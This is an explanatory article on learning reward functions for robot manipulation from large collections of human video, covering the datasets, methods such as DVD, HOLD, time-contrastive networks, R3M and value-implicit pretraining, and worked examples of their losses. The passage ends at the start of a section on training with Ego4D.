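# Rewards for robots learned from large collections of human video

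## Why would a robot need a reward learned from videos of people?

A robot can learn a task by trial and error if something scores its attempts. A *human-video reward* is a model that learns to produce these scores only or mainly from videos of people. It takes a camera image and a goal, given as a picture or a sentence, and outputs a number that should rise as the scene gets closer to the goal. Researchers have built such models since about 2016, mostly for manipulation, which means grasping and moving objects. They use human video because progress is hard to measure on a real robot, while footage of people handling things is plentiful.

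### Learning from reward

Take a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper that has to open a microwave door while a camera films the scene. The arm's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, for instance from a camera image to a small movement of the arm. After each movement the robot receives a *reward*, which is just a number, and training adjusts the policy so that it accumulates as much reward as possible. More exactly, training maximizes the *return*, a sum in which a *discount* γ, a number a little below 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

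return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the robot gets a single reward of 1 when it gets the door open and nothing before that. Discounting then gives a higher return to an arm that opens the door sooner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an arm that needs 50 steps earns a return of about 0.61, and an arm that needs 200 steps earns about 0.13.

A *value function* estimates the future return from a given state. The value is high when the gripper is already around the handle and low when the arm is folded away, although the robot has received no reward yet in either case. A *goal-conditioned* value function also takes the goal as an input, so one network can be used both for opening a microwave and for shutting a drawer.

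Value measures progress if the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal and 0 from then on. Without discounting, a value of −40 means that 40 steps remain. This number of steps is the *temporal distance* between the current frame and the goal frame. Discounting compresses the scale. At γ = 0.9, states 30 and 40 steps from the goal have values of about −9.6 and −9.9, which are hard to tell apart with a noisy estimate.

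The easiest reward to specify is the one in the first example, a *sparse reward* that arrives only on completion, but it is hard to learn from because an untrained policy moves more or less at random. If reaching the handle, gripping it, pulling the latch free and swinging the door wide each happen by luck one time in ten, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt a minute, the first success takes about a week of continuous running. Until then every attempt scores zero, even one that frees the latch. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a signal at the end cannot show whether an action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier progress, and that the problem grows with the length of the task. A laboratory cannot simply run more attempts, as a video-game researcher might,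 because large-scale trial and error on physical robots is slow, costly and dangerous, according to *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024).

The usual remedy is a *dense reward*, a signal at every step. In a simulator, an engineer can write one in a line, such as the angle of the door minus the distance from gripper to handle, because the simulator stores both quantities. A real robot has a camera image, which doesn't directly provide either number. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by this gap, since real tasks come with neither a privileged record of the state of the world nor a well-shaped reward defined over it. An angle sensor on a microwave's hinge would solve the problem for that microwave, but it wouldn't help with a task like folding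 a towel. Some recent methods have a language model write the reward as a program, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the program still depends on state variables that are noisy, incomplete or missing in open, real scenes.

A person shown two photographs of the kitchen can easily pick the one in which the door is closer to open, without needing coordinates. A network that could make the same comparison would give the robot a *progress reward*, a dense reward that rises as the task nears completion. Training such a network requires a source of examples.

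### What human video offers and what it lacks

Recordings of robots, the obvious source of training data, are scarce. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 50 people spent 12 months collecting DROID, a large robot dataset with 350 hours of recordings from 564 scenes. People film themselves and each other on a far larger scale than any robot laboratory records, in homes and workplaces that no laboratory would think to build. McCarthy and colleagues add that these videos show many of the chores a general-purpose robot would have to do, and how objects behave when people handle them. The actions in the videos are also mostly purposeful. For example, people who reach for a microwave handle generally want the door open, and they open it within a few seconds.

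A video of someone opening a door does not include motor commands that a robot could execute. McCarthy and colleagues argue that adding them afterwards is generally impossible, because a robot's low-level actions do not match the unrestricted range of things people do on film. The video also has no labels for rewards or goals, and it does not record force or touch, which matter when a latch needs a firm tug. When the door moves, the pixels alone may not show whether the hand moved it.

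Another problem is the *embodiment gap*, the difference in body, appearance and movement between the people in the videos and the robot. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, note that hands differ from grippers in shape and range of motion, and that the cameras sit in different places. A person might open a microwave by hooking two fingers behind the handle and flicking the wrist, while the robot has to pinch the handle and move its whole arm through an arc, which hides a different part of the scene. A model trained only on videos of human hands may give a low score to a metal gripper in the right place.

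The actions missing from human video are less of an obstacle for learning a reward than for learning a policy. A robot copying a person would need to know what to do at each instant, but a model can score a scene using only what the camera saw. This is the main attraction of learning rewards from human video, though researchers don't all agree that it is the best use of the material. McCarthy and colleagues recommend focusing on policies and on dynamics models, which predict what happens next.

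Another response to the embodiment gap is to add robot data. A *mixed-corpus reward model* learns from robot recordings and some human video. Many reward models from 2025 and 2026 are of this type, and most of their footage comes from robots. Their results are weak evidence about human-video rewards, and vice versa.

### The main collections

Five collections come up often. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) introduced Something-Something in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They gave crowd workers caption templates such as "Opening something" to act out with objects of their own choosing, in clips of two to six seconds. The chipmaker Qualcomm distributes the larger second version as the *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset*.

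The other four are *egocentric*, meaning they are filmed by a camera on the wearer's head. EPIC-KITCHENS shows people in their own kitchens over several days. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) covers daily life more broadly, in 74 locations across nine countries. EgoDex is more controlled, with wearers doing assigned tasks at a table in an Apple Vision Pro headset, which tracks their hands in three dimensions. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes EgoDex as one of three egocentric sources for training a robot model. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* was filmed entirely in factories, and the company has followed it with *Egocentric-100K*, which is ten times as long.

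| Collection | What it shows | Size | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, version 2 | Single short actions, acted to a caption | 220,847 clips, 174 caption templates | Qualcomm |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Unscripted activity in 45 home kitchens | 100 hours, about 90,000 marked actions | EPIC-KITCHENS |
| Ego4D | Daily life, 931 camera wearers | 3,670 hours | Amirian and colleagues |
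| EgoDex | 194 tabletop tasks, with hand tracking | 829 hours, about 338,000 demonstrations | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* |
| Egocentric-10K | Factory work | 10,000 hours, 192,900 clips | Build AI |
| Egocentric-100K | Manual labor | 100,405 hours, 2,010,759 clips | Build AI |
| DROID, for comparison | Robots under human control | 350 hours | Amirian and colleagues |

Hours of video are a crude measure of a collection's usefulness. EPIC-KITCHENS is the smallest egocentric collection in the table, but it has one labeled action for every four seconds of video, and a microwave is more likely to appear in its kitchens than on a production line. The factory footage is vast and shows hands at work clearly. But its clips have a median length of three minutes, and the dataset cards list no captions or boundaries between actions, so a learner has to find the goal frames itself. Ma and colleagues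 trained their reward model on Ego4D.

In nearly all of this material, the task succeeds. Qualcomm's version of Something-Something enforces a kind of success by including only clips in which five different crowd workers all confirmed that the action matched the caption. Failures are included when a caption describes them. Goyal and colleagues included templates for pretending to open something and for trying to pour and missing. They deliberately grouped the pretended actions with the real ones so that a network would have to use information about the object, not just the position of the hands. Wang and colleagues also list CaptainCook4D, 94.5 hours of cooking that includes botched procedures. These are exceptions, so a model trained on the big collections gets thousands of examples of doors opening and very few of a hand slipping off the handle.

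### From the order of frames to a reward

The data contains no rewards, so most methods use time as their training signal. They assume that **later frames of a successful video are closer to the goal**. In a three-second clip of someone opening a microwave, the hand is in the air in frame 1, on the handle in frame 30 and pulling the door ajar in frame 60, and the door is wide open in frame 90. Any two frames make a training example with a known answer, so the 90 frames yield 4,005 examples without any annotation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the most common way to produce progress labels automatically, but note that it works only to the extent that progress increases with time, which it does not when the person pauses or has to try again.

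Many of these models work with *embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network turns an image or a sentence, so that distances between them can be measured. Write φ(o) for the embedding of the current camera image and φ(g) for that of a photograph of the open microwave. Ma and colleagues take as their score the negative of the distance between the two,

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

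which climbs toward zero as the scene comes to resemble the goal. The reward for a step is the change in the score:

reward = S(next frame; goal) − S(current frame; goal).

Suppose the distances to the goal over four successive frames are 10, 8, 9 and 3. The scores are −10, −8, −9 and −3, and the three rewards are +2, −1 and +6. The arm moved toward the handle, drifted off a little, then pulled the door most of the way. The rewards add up to 7, the total fall in distance, because every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The arm can't accumulate reward by rocking the door back and forth, since each backward swing cancels the reward from the forward swing. If the designer dropped the negative rewards, the arm would gain reward with every cycle.

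With a discount the cancellation is no longer exact (at γ = 0.9 the example comes to 5.96), and this is where the difference of scores meets an older result. *Potential-based shaping* means taking some reward R and adding to it the discounted change in a score of the state,

γS(next) − S(current).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the best policy for R unchanged. The discounted additions again form a telescoping sum, which over a long run totals −S(first frame). That total is fixed before the robot moves, so the additions change every policy's return by the same amount. They can still make learning much faster, because the robot gets feedback immediately.

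Ma and colleagues use the result to take their own reward apart:

S(next) − S(current) = (1 − γ)S(next) + [γS(next) − S(current)].

The bracket is a shaping term. In the first step of the example, with γ = 0.9, it equals 2.8 and the other part equals −0.8, which add up to the reward of +2. The guarantee therefore applies to the best policy for (1 − γ)S, which is the learned score on a smaller scale. If S scores open doors incorrectly, shaping does not correct the error.

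### What the reward is for

The simplest use is online reinforcement learning, in which the robot acts, collects the learned reward at every step and uses it to improve its policy. A more cautious designer keeps the sparse reward for actually opening the door and adds the learned score as shaping. By the theorem, the best policy is still the one that opens the door, so a poor score slows learning without changing the goal. The designer still needs a way to detect that the door is open, but this is easier than measuring every stage of opening it.

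In planning, the robot uses the reward to rank actions before taking them. A simulator or learned dynamics model predicts the frames that would follow from many candidate movements, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest total reward, then repeats the process. Without a discount, the scores of the intermediate frames cancel, so the ranking depends only on the score of each candidate's last predicted frame.

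The reward can also pick out the useful steps in existing recordings. Given demonstrations of mixed quality, a policy can learn to imitate each recorded step with a weight that grows with its reward. The weight is commonly e raised to the power of the reward divided by a constant. With a constant of 2, the steps that earned +2, −1 and +6 get weights of about 2.7, 0.6 and 20, so the policy mostly learns the last of these, the pull on the door. This use needs no new trials on the robot, so it is the least expensive and the safest for the hardware.

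A score good enough for one of these jobs may fail at another. Zhang and colleagues observe that picking the better of two recordings requires only a correct ordering, so a model can do it well even if its numbers have no absolute meaning. Planning requires a score that changes smoothly, gives useful guidance near the current state and takes little compute, since it must be calculated many times. A model that recognizes an open door perfectly but gives every closed door the same score would not help a planner.

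## What were the first ways to learn a score from human video?

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers learned a score from human video in two ways. Some trained a model to recognize which task a video shows, and rewarded the robot when the model recognized the right task in footage of the robot. Others trained a model to judge how close in time two frames of a video are. Only the first method needs a label on every clip, because the timing of frames is already in the video.

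### Recognizing the task

In *Concept2Robot*, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) used a video classifier as the reward. If a simulated robot was supposed to open a drawer, they passed a video of its attempt to a network trained to name human actions, and the network's score for opening something became the reward. They trained a separate policy for each task this way, then trained a single policy to imitate all of them, given a written instruction and an image of the starting scene. In simulation, the combined policy learned a large percentage of its 78 training tasks. The classifier scores an attempt only from the video, so the reward measures, in the abstract's words, "how well the robot visually appears to perform the task".

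The classifier covered only the 174 caption templates of Something-Something, and its training clips included no robots. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) addressed both limits with the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), a network that estimates the probability that two videos show the same task. A user can then specify a task outside the templates by filming it once.

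DVD trains on triplets of videos. Two of them, d and d′, show the same task, for example a person closing a laptop and a robot closing a drawer. The other, e, shows a different task, such as someone pushing a cup from left to right. Writing R for the network's output, the loss for the triplet is

−log R(d, d′) − log(1 − R(d, e)).

If the network scores the matching pair 0.9 and the mismatched pair 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If it scores both pairs 0.5, the loss is 1.39. A laptop and a drawer look nothing alike, so the network can score such pairs well only by recognizing what happens to the object.

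The human videos came from up to 15 Something-Something templates, with 853 to 3,170 clips each. There were only 120 robot videos for each of three tasks in simulation, so Chen and colleagues drew about half of every training batch from them. DVD is therefore a mixed-corpus reward model, though an unusual one, because most of its distinct footage shows people. The mismatched video always shows a different task, never a failed attempt at the right one. The template closest to a failure is "poking something so lightly that it doesn't move".

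To act, the robot needs a second network that predicts video. Chen and colleagues let the robot move at random in each scene and trained this network to predict the next frames from the current ones and a sequence of actions. On the real robot, a small arm called the WidowX200, collecting the random movements took about 75 hours, though nobody had to supervise it. The planner then works as follows:

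1. It samples 100 candidate action sequences.
2. The prediction network generates the video that each sequence would produce.
3. DVD compares each predicted video with the human's demonstration and scores the match.
4. On the real robot, the planner fits a new distribution to the 20 best sequences and samples from it again.
5. The robot carries out one of the five best sequences, picked at random.

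Chen and colleagues tested the method on tasks and scenes that were not in the robot training videos. The simulation column averages three new tasks (closing a drawer, turning a faucet and pushing a cup) in the familiar scene. On the real robot, the training scene had a file cabinet and the test scene had a toy kitchen. The robot had to close the kitchen's door, which was a familiar kind of task, and push a tissue box to the left, which was new.

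| Source of the score | New tasks, simulation | Closing the kitchen door, real robot | Pushing the box, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Concept2Robot's classifier | not tested | 4 of 20 | not tested |
| DVD, robot videos only | 33% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| DVD, plus 2 human tasks (3 in simulation) | 42% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| DVD, plus 6 human tasks | 44% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
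| DVD, plus 9 human tasks | 55% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DVD, plus 12 human tasks | 46% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Human video clearly helped, including video of tasks unrelated to the test. The robot-only model closed the drawer in 67% of simulated trials but turned the faucet in only 1%, so it probably sent the arm to roughly the same place whatever the demonstration showed. The best number of human tasks is less certain. With 20 trials per cell, the gap between 13 and 5 successes is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 13 and 9 could be.

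Concept2Robot's classifier, the only score in the table that learned from people alone, did no better than random actions on the real robot. Chen and colleagues had moved it from its original learning procedure into their planner, so they tested only the classifier, not Concept2Robot as a whole. In simulated scenes with new colors, camera angles and layouts, DVD beat the classifier by more than 20 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues concluded that even a little robot footage matters, and DVD did only slightly worse when they cut the robot videos from 120 per task to 20.

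Both models score a whole clip, which suits a planner that ranks complete predictions. Their training doesn't teach them to distinguish a half-shut drawer from a quarter-shut one.

### Steps in a dozen videos

Work on time-based scores began at Google Brain four years before Concept2Robot. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) used only about a dozen phone videos per task, far too few to train a network, so it relied on the internal features of a network already trained to classify photographs. The method divides each video into steps by choosing the cut points that make the frames within a step as similar as possible in those features. It then fits a classifier to each step and adds up the classifiers' outputs, leaving out the first step and doubling the weight from each remaining step to the next. The weights depend only on the order of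 the steps. In a three-step video of a door being opened, the starting pose has a weight of 0, a hand on the handle has a weight of 2 and the open door has a weight of 4.

A real robot arm used the reward to learn to open a door. A person first taught it a motion by moving it through the task, and that motion opened the door about one time in ten. After 11 rounds of reinforcement learning with 10 attempts each, the arm opened the door consistently. It learned about as quickly as an arm whose reward came from a motion sensor in the door handle, even when its own reward came only from videos of people.

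The starting motion made the problem much easier. An arm that succeeds once in ten attempts will probably open the door in the first round, so the reward mainly had to recognize success. It scored the steps in between less reliably. In several test videos, the score for a hand on the handle was noisy or wrong. In one pouring video, the score stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the liquid and the glass looked too similar. The camera also stayed in one place throughout.

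### Time as a teacher

In later work the network's features came from the videos themselves. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, had two people film the same action with two phones, one held still and the other moving around. Take a frame from one phone as the *anchor* a. The *positive* p is the frame that the other phone took at the same moment, and the *negative* n is a frame from a different moment of the same video. Training pushes the embeddings toward

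‖a − p‖² + m < ‖a − n‖²,

where m is a fixed margin. The positive usually looks very different from the anchor, because the angle and background have changed. The negative often looks almost the same, except that there is a little more water in the cup. To satisfy the inequality, the network has to ignore the viewpoint and register the water.

The robot's task was to pour beads from one cup into another, with a single video of a person pouring liquid as its guide. If v is the embedding of a frame of that video and w the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same point in time, the reward is

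−α‖w − v‖² − β√(c + ‖w − v‖²),

where α and β are weights and c is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far off, which gives large corrections early in learning. It flattens out near zero distance, and there the square root keeps the pressure on. The robot earned the most by matching the person frame by frame, at the person's pace.

A KUKA arm started with random movements and, after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, was pouring successfully and consistently. Sermanet and colleagues trained the embedding on about an hour of video, with 20 minutes each of people pouring, people moving or tipping cups in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. They found that the robot footage was important for matching the robot's pouring with the person's.

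They also trained a version on single-camera video, which makes up nearly all existing footage. Here the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is one more than 0.4 seconds away. The arm failed to learn pouring from this reward. When matching a moment to the same point in another pouring video, the single-camera version was off by 26% of the segment's length on average, compared with 19% for the two-camera version and 28% for random guessing. The method therefore worked best with two-camera footage, which hardly exists outside laboratories. It also needed a separate network for each task.

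### InfoNCE and R3M

The inequality has a drawback in training, because a triplet that satisfies it has no further effect. The *InfoNCE* loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, compares the positive with all the negatives at once and never quite reaches zero. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, applied it to time. With d for the distance between two embeddings and n₁ and n₂ for two negatives, the loss for one anchor is

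L = −log [ e^(−d(a,p)) / ( e^(−d(a,p)) + e^(−d(a,n₁)) + e^(−d(a,n₂)) ) ].

In the microwave clip, the anchor is frame 30, with the hand on the handle, and the positive is frame 60, with the door ajar. The negatives are frame 90, with the door wide open, and a frame from a different video, of someone chopping an onion. Suppose the distances from the anchor to these three frames are 1, 2 and 4. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so the fraction is 0.368 / 0.522 = 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If the first two distances were swapped, the fraction would be 0.26 and the loss 1.35.

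The loss also determines how strongly training adjusts the distance to each frame. In the first case, the loss changes at a rate of 0.295 with the distance to the positive, 0.260 with the distance to the open door, and 0.035 with the distance to the onion. The push to separate the two stages of the same task is therefore more than seven times as strong as the push to separate the microwave from the onion, which is already far away.

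R3M trains on Ego4D, whose clips come with short descriptions of what the camera wearer is doing. It adds two terms to the time-contrastive loss. The first, language alignment, trains a small network that takes the first frame, a later frame and a sentence, and outputs a score that should rise as the clip advances and fall when the sentence belongs to another clip. The second penalizes large entries in the embedding, which drives many of them toward zero. Nair and colleagues reasoned that a policy learning from only a few demonstrations is less likely to make errors if it has fewer features to rely on.

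Nair and colleagues built R3M as a visual encoder, not a reward. A robot policy receives the embedding in place of the raw image and learns by imitating demonstrations. On 12 simulated tasks, such policies succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 59% without the sparsity penalty and 53% without language. To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, Nair and colleagues also compared encoders in a simulated kitchen. Policies there succeeded 34% of the time with an encoder trained on still photographs, 42% with one trained by the same method on Ego4D frames, and 53% with R3M. Wang and colleagues still count this kind of pretraining as one of the four main uses of egocentric video. Nair and colleagues left for future work whether the embeddings or the language network could also serve as a reward.

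### Distance to a goal image

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, set out to build a reward and used no robot footage to train it. Their method, Human Offline Learned Distances (HOLD), learns from Something-Something clips without their captions. It estimates the temporal distance from the current image s to a goal image g, so one model can serve any task whose result can be shown in a picture. Earlier methods such as XIRL, which aligns demonstrations of a single task across different bodies, require knowing which videos show that task.

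One version, HOLD-R, uses plain regression. For a frame at time t and another frame δ steps later, it minimizes

( d(s at t, s at t + δ) − δ )².

In the microwave clip, the target for frame 30 is 60 when frame 90 is the goal and 30 when frame 60 is the goal. On held-out human clips, which last about four seconds, the estimates were off by about a second and a half on average.

HOLD-C is the single-camera time-contrastive network trained on all the tasks together, with the same windows of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. It uses the distance between two embeddings as the estimate. This distance is the same in both directions, which is wrong for many tasks, since actions such as dropping an egg take longer to undo than to do. HOLD-R takes its two images in order, so it can give a different estimate for each direction. Ma and colleagues' value-implicit pretraining, which appeared at about the same time,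 also uses a symmetric distance.

The reward for a step is the negative of the remaining distance,

−max(0, d(next, g) − d(g, g)) / T.

People in the clips often sit idle after finishing, so the estimate at the goal may not be zero and has to be subtracted. Alakuijala and colleagues added this reward to a sparse reward of 1 for success, and chose the scaling constant T so that the penalty at the start was about a third. This sum is not potential-based shaping, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They tried rewarding the change in distance instead, but that worked worse, possibly because it was noisier. One step changes the true distance by about one, while the estimates can be off by many frames.

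All policy training took place in simulation. In one task, an arm had to push a puck to a target. Adding HOLD-C to the sparse reward cut the training needed to reach the same return from 800,000 steps to 80,000, a 10-fold speedup. In the other main task, opening a drawer, training with HOLD-C took 150,000 steps to reach a return that the sparse reward alone had not matched after 2.75 million, a speedup of at least 18-fold. However, the drawer task required someone to supply an extra goal image of the gripper in the handle. On three easier tasks the gain was small, because the sparse reward already worked nearly as well as a reward with access to the objects' true positions.

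Without the sparse reward, HOLD was much weaker. It was enough for closing a drawer, but in the pushing task the arm quickly learned to copy its own pose in the goal image and ignored the puck. Alakuijala and colleagues attribute this to the arm's position, which predicts elapsed time so well that the model gives too little weight to anything else. They suggest that for tasks in which objects change position, HOLD works better for guiding exploration alongside a sparse reward than as the whole reward.

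Alakuijala and colleagues also tested two older scores on the pushing and drawer tasks. The frame-by-frame reward of time-contrastive networks did poorly even with human videos shot to resemble the robot's scene. They attribute this to slight differences in starting position, cropping or speed. Distance in R3M's embedding, which Nair and colleagues had left open as a possible score, did help when added to the sparse reward. HOLD-C still did better than R3M on both tasks, although it had learned from about 200 hours of video compared with R3M's 3,500.

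Choosing the best reward model from human video alone would save a great deal of robot time, but *value-order correlation* (VOC) did not identify the better model in comparisons by Alakuijala and colleagues. VOC is the correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the frames' order in time. On held-out human clips, HOLD-R reached a VOC of about 0.71 with a conventional image network and 0.67 with a video transformer, but policies trained slightly faster with the transformer. HOLD-C reached 0.66 with a transformer and 0.62 with the conventional network, although the conventional network made the better reward. HOLD-C also beat HOLD-R at pushing despite its lower correlation.

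## How does value-implicit pretraining learn distance to a goal without actions?

HOLD learned temporal distance by regression, using the number of frames between two images as the label. Ma and colleagues instead treated the people in the videos as agents solving their own reinforcement-learning problem, and derived a distance from that problem's value function. They trained their method, *value-implicit pretraining* (VIP), only on Ego4D, with no robot footage. Reinforcement learning is normally about choosing actions, but video doesn't record any, so the derivation first has to remove them.

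### The objective with actions still in it

*Offline* reinforcement learning improves a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without new attempts. Ma and colleagues set up such a problem for the human body: given recordings of people, find the policy that would best reach a goal image g. Offline policies tend to go wrong by picking actions that never occur in the recordings, because no recording contradicts an inflated estimate of where those actions lead. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the data:

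maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(oₜ; g) ] − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_D).

Here oₜ is the image at step t. The policy's *occupancy* ρ is the share of time it spends in each combination of image and action, with later steps counting for less, and ρ_D is the same share in the recordings. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when ρ and ρ_D are the same and grows as the policy does things that people in the videos rarely did.

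Both halves of this expression depend on actions, because the policy outputs them and the penalty compares them, but Ego4D contains only images. There is also no convenient way to write down the set of actions a human body can take. Ma and colleagues added a placeholder action to every transition, standing for whatever the person really did, and then rewrote the problem so that the placeholder disappears.

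### How the actions drop out

The rewriting uses a *Fenchel dual*. This converts a constrained optimization problem into a different one that has a variable for each constraint and, under suitable conditions, the same best value. To apply it, treat the occupancy ρ itself as the unknown. It can't take just any form, because the time a policy spends at an image has to match the time it spends arriving there:

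time at o = (1 − γ) · (chance of starting at o) + γ · (time at images that lead to o).

A policy can't spend half its time looking at an open microwave without also spending some time on the frames in which the door swings open. There is one such constraint per image, so the dual problem has one variable per image, V(o; g), which is the goal-conditioned value function.

Adding the constraints to the objective, each multiplied by its V, and collecting terms gives

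(1 − γ) · E[V(first frame)] + E_ρ[e] − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_D), where e = r(current) + γV(next) − V(current).

The quantity e is the *one-step error*. It measures how far the value of an image disagrees with the reward there plus the discounted value of the image that follows. For any given V, the occupancy that maximizes the last two terms has a known solution, and the maximum is

log E_D[exp(e)],

where the average runs over the transitions in the recordings. A small case shows the identity at work. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common transitions, with errors of 0 and 1. The best occupancy raises the share of the second from 50% to 73%. Its average error is then 0.73, the penalty for departing from the recordings is 0.11, and the difference is 0.62. The logarithm of the average of e⁰ and e¹ is also 0.62.

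The occupancy has now gone, and with it the policy. What remains is

minimize over V: (1 − γ) · E[V(first frame)] + log E_D[exp(r(current) + γV(next) − V(current))].

Everything in it depends on pairs of consecutive images, so a learner can estimate it from video alone.

The cancellation assumes that the same action in the same scene always has the same result. Otherwise, the error would contain the average value over all the images that could have followed the person's action, and estimating that average requires knowing the action. Instead of that average, Ma and colleagues use the one image that did follow. If someone tosses a towel at a hook and it catches one time in five, the formula treats a recorded catch as if the same toss would catch every time.

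### A reward of −1 until the goal

The dual works for any reward that depends only on the image and the goal. Ma and colleagues chose a reward of −1 at every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps left to reach the goal. This reward needs no labels because the goal is the last frame of the clip.

Write d(k) for that discounted number at frame k. It is zero at the goal, and before that it satisfies

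d(k) = 1 + γ · d(k + 1).

VIP uses γ = 0.98. The frame one step from the goal is at distance 1, the frame two steps away is at 1 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98, and the frame three steps away is at 1 + 0.98 × 1.98 = 2.94. A frame n steps away is at distance (1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 0.02, which never exceeds 50.

| Frame of the microwave clip | Steps to the goal | Distance d | Reward for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
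| 1, hand in the air | 89 | 41.7 | 0.17 |
| 30, hand on the handle | 60 | 35.1 | 0.30 |
| 60, door ajar | 30 | 22.7 | 0.56 |
| 89, door almost fully open | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The last column is the fall in distance over the following frame, which is the reward the robot would receive. The reward for a step near the end of the task is about six times the reward for a step at the beginning. In a 150-frame clip, the longest in VIP's training set, the reward for the first step is only 0.05, and errors in the network could easily hide a reward that small.

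### From a value function to a distance between embeddings

Ma and colleagues used the score S from their reward, the negative distance between two embeddings, as the value V, whereas a conventional method would train a separate network to output V. Training the image encoder φ therefore trains the value function as well, which is why the name contains the word "implicit".

The last step is to turn the dual into a loss for φ. The dual minimizes over V but maximizes over φ. Ma and colleagues assume that V is already the best one, flip the sign to get something to minimize, and use Jensen's inequality to move the minus sign inside the exponential, which makes the loss an upper bound on the original expression. With r = −1 and V = −d, the result is

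L = (1 − γ) · d(first) + log E_D[exp(1 + γ · d(next) − d(current))].

The paper's final equation and the algorithm box below it print this formula with the two distances swapped, as 1 + d(current) − γ · d(next). The 2023 conference version by Ma and colleagues has the same error, and *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) reprints it. The paper's own pseudocode has the correct signs. It computes the exponent as V(current) + 1 − γV(next), which equals the formula above when V = −d. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same lead author, also uses these signs in the loss.

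The order of the two distances in the exponent matters. Suppose a frame two steps from the goal has distance 1.98 and the next frame has distance 1. The correct exponent is 1 + 0.98 − 1.98 = 0, as it should be for distances that satisfy the recursion. The printed version gives 1 + 1.98 − 0.98 = 2. A learner could reduce that number by pulling the earlier frame toward the goal and pushing the later one away, which is the opposite of what it should learn.

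Even the correct loss does not quite enforce the recursion. In a clip of three steps with distances of 2.94, 1.98 and 1, every exponent is zero and the loss is 0.02 × 2.94 = 0.06. If all the distances double, they no longer satisfy the recursion, but every exponent becomes −1 and the loss falls to −0.88. The theory assumes that time continues after the goal, at a distance of zero, and those extra steps would fix the scale, but VIP's training clips stop at the goal. A small weight penalty in training probably limits the growth, but it is safer to compare VIP's distances with each other than to convert them into numbers of steps.

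### Why the authors call it implicit time contrast

The loss has two opposing terms. The first, (1 − γ) · d(first), pulls the first frame of a clip toward the goal frame. The second, an exponential term, pushes the current frame away from the goal and pulls the next frame toward it.

Ma and colleagues show that the dual can be rearranged into the same form as InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that R3M uses, but it assigns the frames differently. In R3M's loss, the frame of the open microwave door was a negative for the frame of the hand on the handle. In VIP, the open door is the goal, and its frame is the anchor. The positive is the clip's first frame, which is farthest from the goal in time, and the negatives are pairs of neighboring frames from the middle.

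The first frame ends up farthest from the goal, even though the loss pulls it closer, because the one-step pushes add up. Frame 89 has to sit about one unit from the goal to bring its one-step error to zero, frame 88 about one unit beyond that, and so on back to the start. No term in the loss directly requires frame 30 to be farther from the goal than frame 60. That separation follows from the chain of one-step comparisons, and the pull on the first frame keeps the distances from growing larger than those comparisons require.

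Ordinary time contrast is coarser because it doesn't specify how the distance to the goal should change from one frame to the next, so the distance can rise and fall along the way. Ma and colleagues illustrated this by using each loss to train two-dimensional embeddings, which they could plot, on 100 simulated robot demonstrations of opening a sliding door. VIP's path ran smoothly to the goal, while the path from ordinary time contrast had many local minima, points where any small movement increases the embedding distance to the goal.

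The VIP paper also proves that if the embedding distance equals the true optimal value, it shrinks at every step of an optimal path. Applying the proof to video requires assuming that people head more or less directly for whatever the last frame shows. This assumption is less plausible in VIP's training, which cuts random segments out of the clips and treats the last frame of each as a goal. For example, if someone reaching for a microwave pauses to answer a question and the segment ends there, VIP treats their movements as the shortest path to standing still.

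In one ablation, Ma and colleagues trained a second model with the same data and the same embedding distance, but with a loss that simply squares the one-step error and has no term that pulls the first frame toward the goal. The squared error is smallest when the recursion holds exactly, so this loss is a cleaner way to count steps than VIP's. As a reward for planning, the second model beat every earlier encoder on tasks that started near the object, but it was far less effective than VIP on tasks that started farther away. Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's advantage to the pull on the first frame, which links the beginning of a task to its end. That is plausible, but VIP's loss also uses an exponential where the other uses a square, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

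### Training on Ego4D

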